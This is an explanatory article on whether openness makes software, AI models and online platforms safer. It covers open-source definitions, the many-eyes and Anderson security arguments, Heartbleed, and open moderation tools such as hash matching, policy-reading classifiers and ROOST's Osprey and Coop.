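# Open digital safety: what open-source communities can contribute to the safety of AI and online systems

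## What is open digital safety?

Open digital safety is the attempt to make software, online platforms and AI systems safer by developing them, or the tools that protect them, in public view. The phrase is not an established term, but it describes activities as different as volunteers repairing flaws in code that millions of computers run, a company publishing an AI model for anyone to download, and a non-profit giving small platforms a free tool for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM). All of them rest on the idea that people outside an organisation will find and fix problems that people inside it miss, if they can see and change what they use. Programmers have argued over that idea for decades, and AI has reopened the argument, partly because it is no longer obvious what "open" means.

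### What can be open

A developer may open some parts of a system and keep others private. The oldest example is program code. Programmers write human-readable source code, which a computer translates into a compiled form that is practically unreadable to people. A company that sells only the compiled form, or runs the program on its own servers, keeps its system closed.

An AI model also has code, but most of its behaviour comes from its weights, or parameters. These are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The model learns from training data, such as text or images, which developers often keep private even when they release the weights.

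Safety tools can be open too, including safety classifiers, which are models that judge whether a message or a picture breaks a stated rule. A tool and the system it protects don't both have to be open. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) points to closed moderation services that developers can put around open models, and to open tools that protect the privacy of people who use closed ones. The OECD's definition of AI openness includes safety tools alongside weights, code, datasets, documentation and computing resources, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*.

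These are all things that one party can give to another. Decision-making is harder to fit in. Someone has to choose which changes a project accepts, which problem reports get attention first, and when a new version is ready. A company can publish all of its code and still make these choices in private.

### Open-source software and open-weight models

For software, the meaning of "open source" is fairly settled. *The Open Source Definition* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) sets out ten criteria for a licence. Among other things, anyone may sell or give away copies, the source code must be available in the form a programmer would prefer for changing it, and anyone may make modified versions. Two further criteria bear directly on safety because they prevent a licence from excluding any person, group or field of use. A licence that forbids the use of a program in weapons is therefore not an open-source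 licence, however sensible the restriction.

AI models fit the scheme badly. Programmers change a program by editing its source code, but nobody can read a model's weights the way they read code. Fine-tuning, or further training to change how a model behaves, requires only the weights, but finding out why the model behaves as it does may also require the training data and code. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative therefore published a separate Open Source AI Definition. It keeps four freedoms (to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose) and requires the weights, the complete code that trained and runs the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The data requirement is a compromise. Developers must describe all the data and list where others can get any that is available, but they need not release data they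 cannot share, such as medical records.

Few well-known models meet the new definition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most models called open source are more accurately "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the weights, whether or not the rest is public. Meta, for example, releases its Llama models with restrictive licence conditions and without their training code. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list Llama, Mistral's Mixtral, IBM's Granite and many other commercial systems as falling outside the definition.

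In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) try to classify the degrees of openness between closed and fully open models. They separate two things that the word "open" can mean. Completeness is how much of the material from a model's development the producer releases, and openness is whether the licence on each piece lets people use, change and share it freely. They list 17 components and sort them into three classes, each including everything in the one before.

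| Class | What the producer releases | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | The model's design, final weights, technical report, test results, model card and data card | Run, study, change and redistribute the model |
| II, Open Tooling | Class III, plus the code for training, testing and running the model, and the test data | Check the producer's claims and debug the model |
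| I, Open Science | Class II, plus the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper and intermediate checkpoints | Reproduce the model and audit its whole development |

A model card is a short document on a model's intended uses, risks and test results, and a data card describes a dataset in a similar way. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. White and colleagues give no class to a producer whose licence restricts how the weights are used, whatever else it publishes. They grade only completeness and expressly warn readers against taking their classes for a gradient of openness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is therefore not quite right to describe both their scheme and the Open Source Initiative's definition as treating openness as a spectrum.

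Olmicro, a family of five small language models, is an example of a nearly complete release. The research institute Ai2 announced it on 30 November 2026 in *Introducing Olmicro*. The public can download the final weights, 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, the training data, the training code and the evaluation results. The models are small enough for outsiders to put these materials to practical use. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, takes about a day for the smallest model on a single machine with eight current data-centre chips, and about a week for the largest on sixteen such machines. Public data also lets researchers look for the causes of a fault. In an earlier project, the company Goodfire used Ai2's open training material to trace unwanted behaviour in a model back to individual training examples, which nobody can do with weights alone.

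One day after Olmicro, Amazon released Ergo, a model for programming and office tasks that Amazon (2026) describes as "fully open-weights". Anyone can download and adapt it. But according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), the licence is Amazon's own, not an open-source one. Firms that host the model for others need a separate contract once their total revenue reaches $20 million in twelve months. The licence also prohibits a list of uses, deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards, and using Ergo to reconstruct its training data. The last restriction suggests that Amazon does not intend the data to be public. The hardware requirements limit access at least as severely as the licence does. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight data-centre chips, depending on the type, so most people who are free to inspect Ergo cannot run it.

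Under the strict definitions, then, Ergo is neither open source nor in any class of the Model Openness Framework. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers acknowledged that the meaning of "open-weight" and "open source" AI "remains contested" and offered a shared vocabulary. According to the Open Source Initiative, which helped prepare it, "Weights Available" refers to models under proprietary licences and "Open Weights" to models under open-source ones. A third label, "Open Source AI with Open Data", is for systems whose weights, code and full training data are all free under an open-source licence. Ergo would count only as "Weights Available". In common usage, "open-weight" still has a broader meaning. Tse and colleagues, like Amazon, use it for any model whose parameters the public can download.

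The dispute over how to define "open source" matters for both regulation and safety. The European Open Source AI Index, which compares models on 14 dimensions of openness, warns of "open-washing", in which a developer opens one part of a system and advertises the whole as open. It adds that a loose definition could let such developers claim exemptions that EU law reserves for open-source AI. Buyers may also assume that outsiders have examined an "open source" model's training data when none have seen it.

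### Security, trust and safety, and AI safety

"Safety" is hardly clearer than "open". A messaging app with a built-in chatbot, for example, can be unsafe in different ways. An attacker might use a flaw in the app's code, which security researchers call a vulnerability, to read private conversations. Preventing this is the job of security. A user might also harass or groom another user through features that work exactly as designed. Protecting people from this is the job of trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse, exploitation and harmful content on platforms. Or the chatbot might give a user a dangerous dose for a medicine, or instructions for making a poison, with no flaw in the code and no other user involved. This is a problem of AI safety, which concerns harmful behaviour by models and harmful uses of them.

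Software vulnerabilities, harassment and unwanted model behaviour are different kinds of failure, and they need different repairs. A vulnerability is usually in a specific part of the code, and a programmer can remove it by correcting that part. Harassment can't be fixed once in this way, because the people responsible adapt to each new rule, so a platform needs moderators and tools for as long as it has members. A model's developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but can't be sure that the behaviour is gone. If the weights are public, the developer also can't recall old copies, and people may keep using them.

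In practice the fields overlap. Tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards and producing harmful output is an attack, which looks like a security problem, but the harmful output is a matter for AI safety. The attacker may then post that output on a platform, where trust and safety staff have to deal with it. Yet specialists in these fields do not always talk to each other. François and colleagues found that people in trust and safety and people in "responsible AI" use different terms and different lists of harms and work in separate organisations, which makes it harder for them to share tools and methods.

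The fields share arguments more easily than tools. François and colleagues call the case for open AI models "a natural extension" of an older debate over whether to publish security tools that attackers could also use. They cite officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, who reported a general consensus among security specialists that publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers. The comparison is a reasonable starting point, but a general-purpose model can do thousands of things, unlike a program that only tests networks for weaknesses, and defenders do not have a ready answer to all of them. A good record for openness in security is some evidence about AI safety, but it cannot replace evidence from AI itself.

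### Who does what in an open project

In most open-source software projects, a contributor, who may be a volunteer or a paid employee, writes a change and proposes it in public. A maintainer reads the proposal, asks for corrections, and accepts or rejects it. Maintainers also decide when to release new versions and usually receive the reports of vulnerabilities. A large project may have dozens of maintainers, while a small one may have only one, who works on it in the evenings, even if banks and hospitals depend on the software.

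Foundations such as the Linux Foundation host projects so that no single company controls them. Companies play several roles at once: they pay contributors, fund foundations, run their own projects, and build products on code that others wrote. The last role makes them downstream users, a group that includes practically everyone who makes software. White and colleagues cite estimates that 96% of code bases contain open-source software and that it makes up as much as 90% of some software stacks, the layers of programs on which a product runs. Safety also depends partly on downstream users, because a maintainer can publish a repair within hours, but it protects nobody until the people who run the software install it.

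AI projects divide these roles differently. Communities train some models together, and White and colleagues credit volunteer groups such as EleutherAI and BigScience with leading the early open development of language models. More often, a company trains a model by itself and publishes the finished weights, which opens the model but not its development. Outsiders can fine-tune and share their own versions, but the original may have no maintainer who incorporates their improvements.

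This leaves a lot to the downstream users who turn a model into a product. François and colleagues write that these users are often "the final link" between safety advice and real operation. Developers who rent a closed model through an online service usually get some content filters with it, while those who download an open model have to choose, install and update the filters themselves. To correct a closed model, its host can replace it for every user at once, but as Tse and colleagues observe, an update to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

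### The 2023 letter and the 2024 meeting

The present debate took shape around the AI Safety Summit that the UK government held in autumn 2023. Some participants in the wider discussion thought the most capable models were too dangerous to release openly. In October, Columbia University and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, replied with an open letter, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It concedes that criminals can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but argues that the same is true of proprietary technology. The signatories call the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection "naive at best, dangerous at worst". In the letter's best-known line, they describe openness as "an antidote, not a poison", because they believe public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

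The letter's 1,821 signatories include the security expert Bruce Schneier and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. They also include Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, whose companies were publishing model weights and had a commercial stake in being allowed to continue. The signatories offer no cases or figures for their central statement and appeal instead to experience, which in 2023 was mostly with software.

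Mozilla and Columbia followed the letter with a series of meetings. The meeting on openness and safety took place in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, after six weeks of preparation, and brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. It aimed to identify the tools and research people need to build safely with open models, and to feed the findings into the AI Action Summit in France the following February. François and colleagues, who wrote up the proceedings, conclude that openness "can enhance safety", but list serious gaps in the tools then available. This conclusion is more careful than the letter's, but it comes from a group that had gathered to promote open approaches, with funding from the letter's two organisers, and it does not rest on a comparison between open and closed systems.

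The larger claim, that openness leads to safer systems and to better responses when something goes wrong, needs such a comparison. Either benefit can occur without the other. A project might have many flaws that its maintainers each repair within a day, and a model might gain a great deal from outside research yet still be easier to misuse than a closed rival. Counting the problems that come to light is not enough, because a closed system may have few published flaws either because it has few flaws or because few people are able to look for them.

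## Why might openness make a system safer?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals its design, so that only the key has to be secret. Security researchers widely accept this rule for designs. Source code is a harder case because programmers make mistakes even when implementing a sound design, and publishing the code exposes those mistakes to attackers as well as to people who could help fix them. Hoepman and Jacobs (2008), in *Increased security through open source*, argue that the rule should still apply to code.

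They begin by distinguishing security, exposure and risk, which people often confuse. They define security as the number and severity of a system's vulnerabilities. Exposure is the likelihood of a successful attack, which also depends on who knows about the vulnerabilities and how hard they are to exploit. Risk combines exposure with the damage an attack would do. When a company first publishes its code, security stays the same because publishing adds no vulnerabilities, but exposure probably rises. The case for openness therefore depends on the long run, and requires some process that removes flaws, or limits the harm they do, faster than attackers can profit from seeing them.

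### Five mechanisms and their conditions

The most familiar reason is that outsiders can read the code, notice flaws and report them. David Wheeler writes in *Open Source Security* that this works only if people actually review the code, some of them can recognize a security flaw, and the fixes reach users. A project with one developer, few users or an unusual programming language will probably fail the first condition.

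When code is open, even a single buyer can hire its own experts to check the developer's claims. Borland's database server InterBase is a good example of what such an examination can find. Some time between 1992 and 1994, Borland deliberately built in a back door, a hidden way for anyone who knew of it to take control of the database. It stayed in the product for at least six years. Borland published the source code in July 2000, and by December developers working on the open version had found the back door. Examining the published code is only a reliable check if it is the code that runs. Most people install a compiled copy that someone else has made, and unless they compile the program themselves, they have to trust that it matches the published code.

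Openness also lets users make repairs themselves. Only the producer can properly repair a closed program, and the producer may be slow, bankrupt or no longer interested. Wheeler adds that an attacker can run a closed program through a decompiler, which turns compiled code back into rough source code. The result is good enough for finding a weakness, but it lacks the names and comments a programmer needs to change the program safely. Secrecy may therefore hinder repair more than attack. But users can benefit only if they have the skill, the tools and the legal right to rebuild the program. Hoepman and Jacobs exclude embedded systems, the software inside devices, because their owners usually can't update them easily.

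Most users will never repair a program themselves, but they can use other people's work. If one user sends a patch to a central repository, everybody else can install it. Programmers have also written general defences, such as checks that catch data spilling out of its allotted memory, which anyone can add to a program whose source is available. Others benefit from a repair only if it is shared, which does not always happen. Wheeler reports that the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, found flaws in other people's programs but did not always tell the original authors. Attackers can also make use of repairs. Wheeler describes a case in which Linux developers repaired a vulnerability and attackers correctly guessed that Windows had a similar one.

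Finally, developers may work more carefully when they know that strangers will read their code. Hoepman and Jacobs expect this pressure to produce cleaner code and better quality control, because sloppy work damages a programmer's reputation. This could improve a program even if no outsider ever reported a flaw, as long as the developers expected readers and cared about their opinion. The idea is plausible, but Hoepman and Jacobs offer little evidence for it, and developers who discover that nobody is reading lose this reason to be careful.

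Opening the development process as well as the code lets strangers submit useful-looking changes that hide a backdoor. Linux developers caught one disguised as an error check in November 2003, but the xz backdoor of 2024 made it into released versions of the software. Hoepman and Jacobs blame lax control over contributions, which they say would harm a closed project just as much. Their answer is only partly right, because a dishonest employee can also sabotage closed code but has to be hired first.

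### Do many eyes find the flaws?

Much of the case for openness depends on somebody reading the code. Eric Raymond's *Release Early, Release Often* tries to explain why Linux, which was built by a loose network of volunteers, worked so well. "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," Raymond wrote, and named the claim Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. It means that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly identify almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. People bring different tools and habits to a program and can search for bugs without much coordination, so each new searcher raises the chance that someone able to spot a given bug will look for it. Torvalds added the correction that the person who finds a bug is usually not the one who fixes it, and that finding it is harder.

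There are two difficulties with applying this law to safety. Raymond does not say how many eyeballs are enough, so a defender of the law can always blame a surviving flaw on having too few. The law is also about bugs in general, not vulnerabilities in particular. Users notice when a program crashes and have a reason to complain, but a vulnerability may cause no trouble until an attacker looks for it, so ordinary users may not notice it, however many there are.

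Elias Levy, who moderated the security mailing list Bugtraq, replied to Raymond in April 2000, "Sure, the source code is available. But is anyone reading it?" (quoted in Schryen's 2011 paper *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*). The excerpts in Linux Today's *Wide Open Source* give two reasons for his doubt. First, attackers rather than reviewers had discovered many of the vulnerabilities in open-source software, and defenders sometimes learned of them only from the tools left behind on a compromised machine. Second, when Trusted Information Systems let customers see the code of its Gauntlet firewall, very few sent comments or bug reports. Wheeler objects that Gauntlet was not open source at the time. Its customers could read the code, but they had little reason to work without pay on a program that somebody else controlled. This objection is fair, but it doesn't address Levy's point about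 attackers.

Openness did not make Mailman, an open-source program for running mailing lists, secure. John Viega, who helped write it, admits in Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security* that for three years it contained glaring holes in code written before Viega knew much about security. Anyone with a little security knowledge and a standard text-search command could have found them in seconds. Viega concludes that letting many people read the code may do more to convince people that a program is secure than to make it secure.

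Anecdotes like these can't show how long flaws usually last. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tried to measure this in OpenBSD, chosen partly because its developers cared so much about security. If flaws lasted a long time there, they would presumably last at least as long elsewhere. The study began with version 2.3, released in May 1998, and traced every vulnerability reported over the next seven and a half years back to the version that introduced it. Of 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in version 2.3. Half of those 87 were still undiscovered 961 days (about 2.6 years) after its release. This figure is a minimum, because the data don't include flaws that nobody had yet found.

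Schryen writes that the figure "seems to refute Raymond's argument". Many security flaws are certainly not "shallow". But Ozment and Schechter also found that people reported 58 of the original flaws in the first half of the study and only 28 in the second. This could mean that review was gradually leaving fewer flaws to find, or that people were searching less, since vulnerability reports do not record how many hours anyone spent. The decline mattered because Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had found that the available data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, in which case finding and fixing flaws would hardly improve the software.

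Later data support the slow improvement. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable with age. Flaws in Firefox were shorter-lived on average, perhaps because it has many more developers, though it also has frequent test versions and a good bug-tracking system. Yet Firefox had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities as OpenBSD relative to its size. Having more people examine the code may therefore shorten the life of a flaw without making the program safer than one written more carefully and examined by fewer people. Neither study includes a closed-source program, so neither can show whether openness caused the improvement.

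The most public test of the many-eyes claim came in 2014 with Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL, an open-source library (a package of ready-made code) that much of the web uses to encrypt connections. Its heartbeat feature lets a computer check that the machine at the other end is still there. The sender supplies some data and states its length, and the receiver sends the same data back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one, so an attacker could send almost nothing, state a length of 64 kilobytes, and get back whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's secret key. The fix was a simple check on the length.

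According to Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, the Heartbleed flaw entered OpenSSL's code on 31 December 2011 and reached users in March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found it two years later, on 21 March 2014. By then, between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, notes that an unpaid volunteer had written the faulty code, and that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free without reviewing it.

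A strict reader of Raymond can correctly reply that OpenSSL did not have enough eyeballs. But accepting that reply means accepting that neither importance nor a permissive licence guarantees review, because so much of the web depended on this code and it still did not attract enough competent readers in two years. A Google security employee and, independently, a security consulting firm eventually found the flaw, and they were hardly the crowd of interested users that Raymond had in mind.

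### Anderson's equivalence argument

If people do read the code, however, some of them will be attackers. Ross Anderson's (2005) *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* shows that, under certain assumptions, openness helps attackers exactly as much as it helps defenders.

Take a large program with many flaws, some easy to find and some very hard. Suppose that a particular flaw shows up at an average rate of ε times per hour of testing, and that developers remove it as soon as it does. The chance that it is still there after t hours is e^(−εt), so the easy flaws go early and the hard ones linger. As long as a flaw remains, it adds ε to the rate at which the program fails. In Anderson's model, the number of flaws with a rate near ε is proportional to K/ε, which means that there are many more hard flaws than easy ones. Adding up their contributions over all values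 of ε gives the failure rate after t hours:

∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K/t

K is a constant that reflects the initial quality of the code. A "failure" is the discovery of a flaw that breaks security, so K/t is also the rate at which an attacker who searches the way the testers did will find such flaws. With K = 1 and t = 1,000, the attacker can expect to search for 1,000 hours before finding one.

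Now suppose that closing the code makes every flaw λ times harder to find, where λ is 10. (Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems, but 10 makes the arithmetic easier.) The testers' 1,000 hours now achieve only as much as 100 hours with the source code, so they leave more flaws behind. An attacker who had the source would find the next flaw at a rate of 1/100 per hour. Without it, the attacker works ten times more slowly, so the rate is 1/1,000, the same as with open code. In symbols, closing the code multiplies K/t by λ because it slows the testers, and divides it by λ because it slows the attacker.

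The same arithmetic gives the result when the two sides do not have the same access:

| Testers have the source | Attacker has the source | Hours the attacker needs to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,000 |
| No | No | 1,000 |
| Yes | No | 10,000 |
| No | Yes | 100 |

The third row shows what a closed developer hopes for, since its own staff can read the code and outsiders can't. Anderson answers that a commercial product may have dozens of such insiders but tens of thousands of outside testers, whose combined effort soon outweighs that of the insiders. That depends on how many people are on each side, and a company that pays enough skilled people to search its own code could keep part of the advantage. The last row shows what happens if closed code leaks after outsiders have done most of the testing. Hoepman and Jacobs describe two leaks. Researchers found serious vulnerabilities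 in the leaked code of Diebold's voting machines, and after parts of Microsoft's Windows NT code leaked, somebody published an attack within days.

### What breaks the symmetry

Anderson's theorem assumes that a program has enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent and follow the same distribution, that people find them at random, and that developers fix them at once. Anderson did not conclude that open and closed systems are equally secure in practice, although some people read the theorem that way. The theorem is useful for finding real differences, which can arise wherever one of these assumptions fails or the two sides put in unequal effort.

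Openness can make a system safer by adding people who search for flaws. If opening the code brings in enough volunteers to triple the hours of testing, the attacker in the example needs 3,000 hours, and the open system is safer. If no volunteers come and attackers read all the code, the open system is less safe than a closed rival with diligent staff. Free-riding makes this second outcome more likely than it may seem. Every company that used OpenSSL would have gained from a review, but each could leave the work to the others. Volunteers also prefer to fix what annoys them. Anderson doubts that they will give a dull component, such as the code that runs a smartcard reader, as much attention as a hostile government might.

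Anderson also tries to estimate the effect from real systems. Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, but Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. The model predicts that it should therefore have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. By that reasoning, Linux must have made up the difference with better code or more effective testing. The comparison is suggestive at most, because it uses the number of users to measure testing and the number of reports to measure security, and neither is a good measure.

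Openness may also change the incentives of whoever has to fix a flaw. Companies often prefer to say nothing about one, since patching it means admitting that earlier assurances were wrong. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson recalls giving a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all nine arguing internally over which department was to blame. Schryen notes that it can be economically reasonable for a vendor not to patch at all if its customers bear most of the cost and its competitors behave the same way. Flaws are harder to keep quiet in an open project, and its maintainers may take more pride in their work. But volunteers can lose interest once a project is no longer new, and nobody can order them to keep doing tedious repairs for years, as a company can with its staff.

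The assumption that flaws disappear as soon as someone finds them fails when patching is slow. Anderson observed that most network attacks used vulnerabilities that already had a patch. For example, Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of Heartbleed attacks in the network traffic they had from before the flaw was announced, but attempts began within a day of the announcement. The 500 most popular sites had all patched the flaw within 48 hours. Among the top million, progress stalled after about two weeks, and 3% of the encrypted sites were still vulnerable almost two months after the announcement.

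Public repairs are a problem for openness because they show attackers where the flaws were. Rescorla concluded, and Anderson repeats, that if flaws are plentiful and independent, removing one hardly makes a patched system safer, while announcing it makes every unpatched system easy to attack. This argument depends on two people rarely finding the same flaw. Heartbleed is a counterexample, since the consulting firm Codenomicon found it twelve days after Google did, and an attacker could have done the same. How quickly open and closed projects release their repairs has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the model.

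### From open components to hoped-for benefits

The arguments so far are about software, and AI models add further conditions. In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) borrow an approach from system safety, the branch of engineering that deals with accidents in complex systems such as aircraft and cars. System safety treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who run it, so an accident can happen even when every part works as intended. Paris and Rismani think openness can fail in the same way. They distinguish between the properties of a release, such as public weights and a permissive licence, the actions it makes possible, such as modifying the model, and the effects people hope will follow.

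One example is a fictional organisation that trains a language model for a dialect spoken by a minority community. It releases the weights, code, training data and documentation under an open licence, which would satisfy most definitions of openness. It hopes that local developers, teachers and public institutions will adapt the model, and that the community will gain more control over the technology it uses.

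After the model is released, speakers of the dialect may still be unable to act on it. They may not know what "open source" means, and so never learn that they can download the model and change it. If they do know, they may not be able to afford the chips that fine-tuning requires, which the organisation cannot control. Technical discussions may never take place in their dialect, or regulations may limit what they can do with their own digital infrastructure.

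The benefits of openness can also be lost later, after some people have adapted the model successfully. If the training data belongs to a third party, the owner may keep the next version private, and the community may have no way to remove its own material. A school that has built the model into its services may lack the money or staff to maintain it, and will then depend on the original developer for help, even though the release was meant to give it autonomy.

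Since the case is invented, it can't show how often any of this happens, and the benefits it describes are inclusion and autonomy more than safety. But the same method is easy to apply to safety. Suppose the dialect model mistranslates the warning on a medicine. A speaker of the dialect is much more likely to notice than the developers are, and this is where the many-eyes argument is strongest. But fixing the error also requires somewhere to report it, somebody with the hardware and skill to correct the model, and clinics that install the new version, none of which public weights and a free licence provide.

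## What open tools protect people on online platforms?

To keep abusive pictures off its service, an online platform has to recognise them, review doubtful cases, remove what breaks the rules, deal with the account responsible and sometimes report it to the authorities. The largest companies have built private systems for all of this, while smaller ones have usually had to rent a system, write their own or go without.

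Platforms that rent safety tools can lose access to them, a risk that open code would reduce. According to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*, Smyte scanned its customers' sites for abuse and spam until Twitter bought the company in 2018. Twitter cut those customers off 30 minutes after announcing the purchase. The chat service Discord was one of them and had to build its own tools. If Smyte's code had been public, its customers could at least have tried to run it themselves.

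Discord later helped found ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that develops free safety software for platforms. It started in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, with money from Google, OpenAI, Roblox and others. *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* (Platformer and Khan, 2025) puts the initial funding at $27 million, while ROOST's own figure is $28 million. ROOST supplies only the tools, and each platform still decides what it allows.

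*Stop Reinventing in Isolation*, by ROOST staff members Blaede and Bertucio, divides a platform's safety work into detection, investigation, review and enforcement. Detection picks out content that may be harmful, and investigation looks for patterns behind it, such as a group of accounts working together. In review, a person or program judges the flagged content against the platform's rules. Enforcement is what the platform then does about it. To see how the tools fit these steps, suppose somebody uploads a picture to a small chat service.

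### Detection: is the picture already known?

The service can first use hash matching to check the picture against images that specialists have confirmed as CSAM. A program reduces the picture to a short string of bits, called a hash or fingerprint, and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known images. The service never needs to hold the abuse images.

Hash matching relies on perceptual hashes, which give similar pictures similar fingerprints. The hashes that programmers use to check whether a file is intact don't work for this, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* mentions to developers one method of producing perceptual hashes, Meta's PDQ.

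Suppose a fingerprint has 256 bits. The known image's fingerprint begins 1011 0010 1110 0101, and the upload's begins 1011 0110 1110 0001. These first 16 bits differ in two places. The full fingerprints differ in nine places because the uploader shrank the picture and saved it at a lower quality. If the service counts a difference of 30 bits or fewer as a match, it flags the upload.

The threshold of 30 is only an illustration, but a number like it could work. If each bit were a coin toss, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 bits, and they would almost never differ in as few as 30. Real photographs have more in common than coin tosses do, so false matches are more likely. A higher threshold catches more of the heavily altered copies, but also more innocent pictures that happen to look alike.

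Hash matching can't recognise a picture that nobody has reported before, so the service also needs a classifier, which estimates how likely a new image is to be abusive. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) links the growing need for classifiers to sextortion (blackmailing people with sexual images) and AI-generated abuse images, both of which involve new material that hash lists don't contain.

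### Classifiers that read the rules

Platforms mostly moderate content other than CSAM, and much of it is legal. A support group for people with addictions and a children's game need different rules about discussing drugs, for example, so a classifier with fixed categories will suit one of them badly. Simple word filters are even worse. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) recall that in 1996 AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of Scunthorpe, England, from signing up for the internet service because the town's name contains a rude word.

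Some newer classifiers take the platform's written policy as part of their input. PolicyLM-1.7B, a small model from the company Musubi, uses the policy to give each message a score between 0 and 1 for each category of violation. It is fast enough for live chat because it doesn't write out an answer word by word, as a chatbot does. Moderators can change a rule by editing the policy instead of retraining the model.

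PolicyLM is part of the ROOST Model Community, a collection of open-weight safety models. Other members include Roblox's Sentinel, which looks for serious risks in large volumes of chat, and Mistral's Shieldstral, which handles text and images. Developers can also use such models as filters around a chatbot.

This flexibility can reduce accuracy. With ROOST's help, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, a model that reasons from a written policy before it gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items found, for two sets of text. The smaller of the model's two versions scored 82.9% and 79.9%, and the larger one did no better. OpenAI also observed that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard,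 and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run. Ponak and colleagues therefore discuss when to let a small model handle most of the content and pass difficult cases to a larger one.

### Why a flag is not enough

Even a classifier that rarely makes mistakes will produce mostly false alarms if harmful content is rare enough. For example, if ten of one million images are harmful, a classifier that finds nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless images will produce about 1,000 false alarms.

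| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful images | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless images | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 flagged images are harmful, which is fewer than one in a hundred. If the service banned everyone whose image was flagged, it could ban about a thousand innocent people to catch nine offenders. Finding the tenth harmful image would barely improve this ratio. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, since about one flag in twelve would then be correct.

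The figure of ten in a million is realistic. Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection software, publishes totals for its customers. Its *2025 Impact* lists 5.3 million suspected CSAM files out of 415.3 billion processed, or about 13 per million. Its *2026 mid-year update* lists 1.4 million out of almost 1.1 trillion, a rate ten times lower. Customers were processing files more than five times as fast as in 2025, and the new files may have been of a different kind, so the drop is not good evidence that abuse became rarer. At the lower rate, though, only about one in every 900 flags from the classifier in the example would be correct.

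### Investigation, review and enforcement

If the picture on the chat service matches no known image but a classifier gives it a high score, the service needs to know more about the account that posted it. Osprey, a rules engine that Discord developed and released through ROOST, is designed for this. A rules engine is a program that checks each event on a platform, such as a login or an upload, against rules that people have written.

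Osprey works with information about the picture, such as its fingerprint and the uploader's internet address. According to the project description that Blacksky hosts, it applies the rules to each event and passes the verdicts to other systems. It can also label accounts so that rules can consider earlier behaviour. For example, the chat service might have a rule that if four accounts less than a day old upload the same picture from the same address within an hour, Osprey labels all four and sends the picture to a reviewer. An analyst can then search past events for other accounts that fit the pattern.

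Rules like this are useful only if staff can write them quickly. ROOST says that safety analysts at the social network Bluesky write them without help from engineers. Its case study quotes Bluesky's staff calling the new rules much easier to read.

The reviewer works in a different program, ROOST's Coop. Coop puts the picture in a queue with similar ones, shows the reviewer its context and records the decision. It also has features to limit how much traumatic material reviewers see. If the reviewer decides that the picture is abusive, Coop can apply the platform's penalty and file a report with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives such reports from platforms. Users can appeal if the platform turns that option on.

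The four steps do not yet form a single open system. When ROOST's *Coop 1.0* appeared in June 2026, Osprey and Coop still ran separately. ROOST was working on a connection that would show reviewers what Osprey had flagged and use their decisions to improve Osprey's rules. Until that exists, a platform that wants to use both tools together has to connect them itself.

### From Cove to Coop

Coop was originally a commercial product, which the startup Cove ran as a hosted service for customers such as Notion, a maker of workplace software. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) describes how the nonprofit bought the technology in July 2025 to release it as open source. Cove had designed the system to run only on its own servers, so ROOST spent several months rebuilding it so that other organisations could install it. ROOST released a first version in February 2026. Version 1.0 followed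 in June, with new hash-matching functions and simpler installation.

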